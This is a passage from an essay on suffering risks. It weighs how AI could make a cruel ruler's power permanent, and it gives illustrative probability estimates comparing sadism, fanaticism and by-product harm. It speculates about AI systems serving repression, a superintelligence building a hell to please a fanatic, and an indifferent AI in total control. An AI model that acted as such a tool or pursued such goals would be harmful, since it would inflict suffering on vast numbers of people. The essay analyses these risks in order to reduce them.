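Cruel rulers have so far depended on soldiers, guards and informers, and they have eventually died. Stalin and Mao kept power until their deaths, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI systems could take over surveillance and repression, so a ruler would need fewer people who might refuse an order. Extending a ruler's life, or copying their brain onto a computer, could make their rule permanent. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with such technology and nobody left to restrain them. The Center for Reducing Suffering hopes that sadism will be rare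 and that law and social pressure will contain it, but warns that new technology could multiply the harm from each sadistic act.

The AI in these scenarios only has to be obedient, not cruel, so research that makes AI systems follow their operators' wishes could reduce the danger from an indifferent machine but increase the danger from a sadistic operator. Althaus and his co-authors also imagine a superintelligent AI that has learned to please a religious fanatic by making the world match the fanatic's beliefs. It might build a hell without being ordered to, because the fanatic expects one to exist. This is speculative, but it would mean that one person's beliefs about punishment could cause suffering even if the AI had no desire to punish anyone.

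Another illustrative calculation shows how human malice could enter the estimate. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI gives one person lasting control, a 5 percent chance that this person strongly wants others to suffer, and a 2 percent chance that such a person would then act on the wish without limit. Together, these give

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 in 100,000.

At 100,000 units, this adds 1 unit to the estimate, about as much as indifference does. However, few tyrants would devote the whole universe to torment. One who spent a thousandth of the resources on punishing enemies, and the rest on palaces and supporters, would cause 100 units of suffering and add only 0.001 to the estimate. The figure of 100,000 suits a machine with a reversed goal better than a human sadist. A fanatic could cause an amount of suffering between the two, particularly if the ideology condemns most of humanity.

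### Why by-products might matter more

Most of the suffering that humans cause is probably a by-product. Althaus and Baumann themselves say that many of the world's biggest problems come mainly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate. Factory farming and the slave trade both fit this pattern. Judging by this record, a forecaster who concentrates on sadists will overlook the main causes of suffering.

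Althaus answers that as technology gives agents more control over the world, what happens depends more on what they want and less on accident. Deaths from hunger and infectious disease, for example, have fallen greatly since 1800. He also thinks selfish people would be easier to bargain with than sadists. Someone who merely wants a cheap workforce of digital minds might accept payment to use a slightly less efficient method that causes much less suffering, but a sadist values the suffering itself and would be giving up part of what they wanted.

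A commenter on Althaus's essay doubted that progress generally reduces by-product suffering. The commenter argued that factory farming made meat cheaper but did more moral harm, and that the most effective way to control AI systems might involve hurting them. Althaus agreed with much of this and said he probably worries more about by-products than the average person working on suffering risks.

The commenter's example shows that the argument is incomplete, because greater control prevents accidental harm only to beings whose welfare matters to whoever has the control. Technology reduced deaths from disease because people wanted to save those who were dying, but it increased the suffering of farm animals because the people who controlled it cared much less about the animals. An indifferent AI would not care about anyone's welfare. It could still agree to cause less suffering in exchange for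 something it wanted, but if it already controlled everything, nobody would have anything to offer.

### The hazard of drawing attention to sadism

If even a small probability of sadism can dominate the estimate, reducing that probability seems like a priority. Althaus and Baumann suggest tests for malevolence that clever people can't cheat, which could be used to screen candidates for powerful positions. They also want the public to know more about dark traits. But they warn that discussing genetic selection against these traits could inspire abuse. For example, a regime might label rebelliousness "antisocial" and try to breed it out.

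Buhler's *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* raises a more basic problem. By default, it seems very unlikely that any agent would create astronomical suffering out of sadism, but researching or publicising the possibility could make it more likely by spreading the ideas that lead to sadism. In the simple estimate, raising *p* from 1 in a million to 2 in a million would add 0.1 units, so a campaign with that side effect would have to prevent more than 0.1 units to do any good. Like other stories about hostile machines, such writing might also influence AI systems trained on it.

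Buhler allows that publicity might instead reduce sadism, by persuading people that it is horrible and helping those with sadistic tendencies to overcome them. He proposes looking for historical evidence on whether sadism became more or less common as people learned about it, and running surveys and experiments. Until somebody does this, the size and even the direction of the effect are unknown.

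Buhler also argues that reducing sadism might not reduce total suffering risk, because sadism might go together with traits that make a civilisation less likely to survive and spread. Althaus and Baumann, for instance, associate malevolence with extreme risk-taking and expect malevolent leaders of an AI project to ignore more warning signs. Suppose that keeping such people out of power reduces the probability of sadistic control by 1 in a million, which prevents 0.1 units of expected suffering. Suppose it also makes a civilisation 20 percentage points more likely to survive and settle space, and that such a civilisation causes 1 unit of suffering on average through conflict and by-products. That adds 0.2 units, so total expected suffering rises.

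Knutsson (2025) notes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures against one risk may increase another. In this example, the risk increases only because a civilisation survives, which many people would welcome for the good lives it might contain. The calculation leaves those lives out, so it can't by itself show that keeping sadists out of power would be a mistake.
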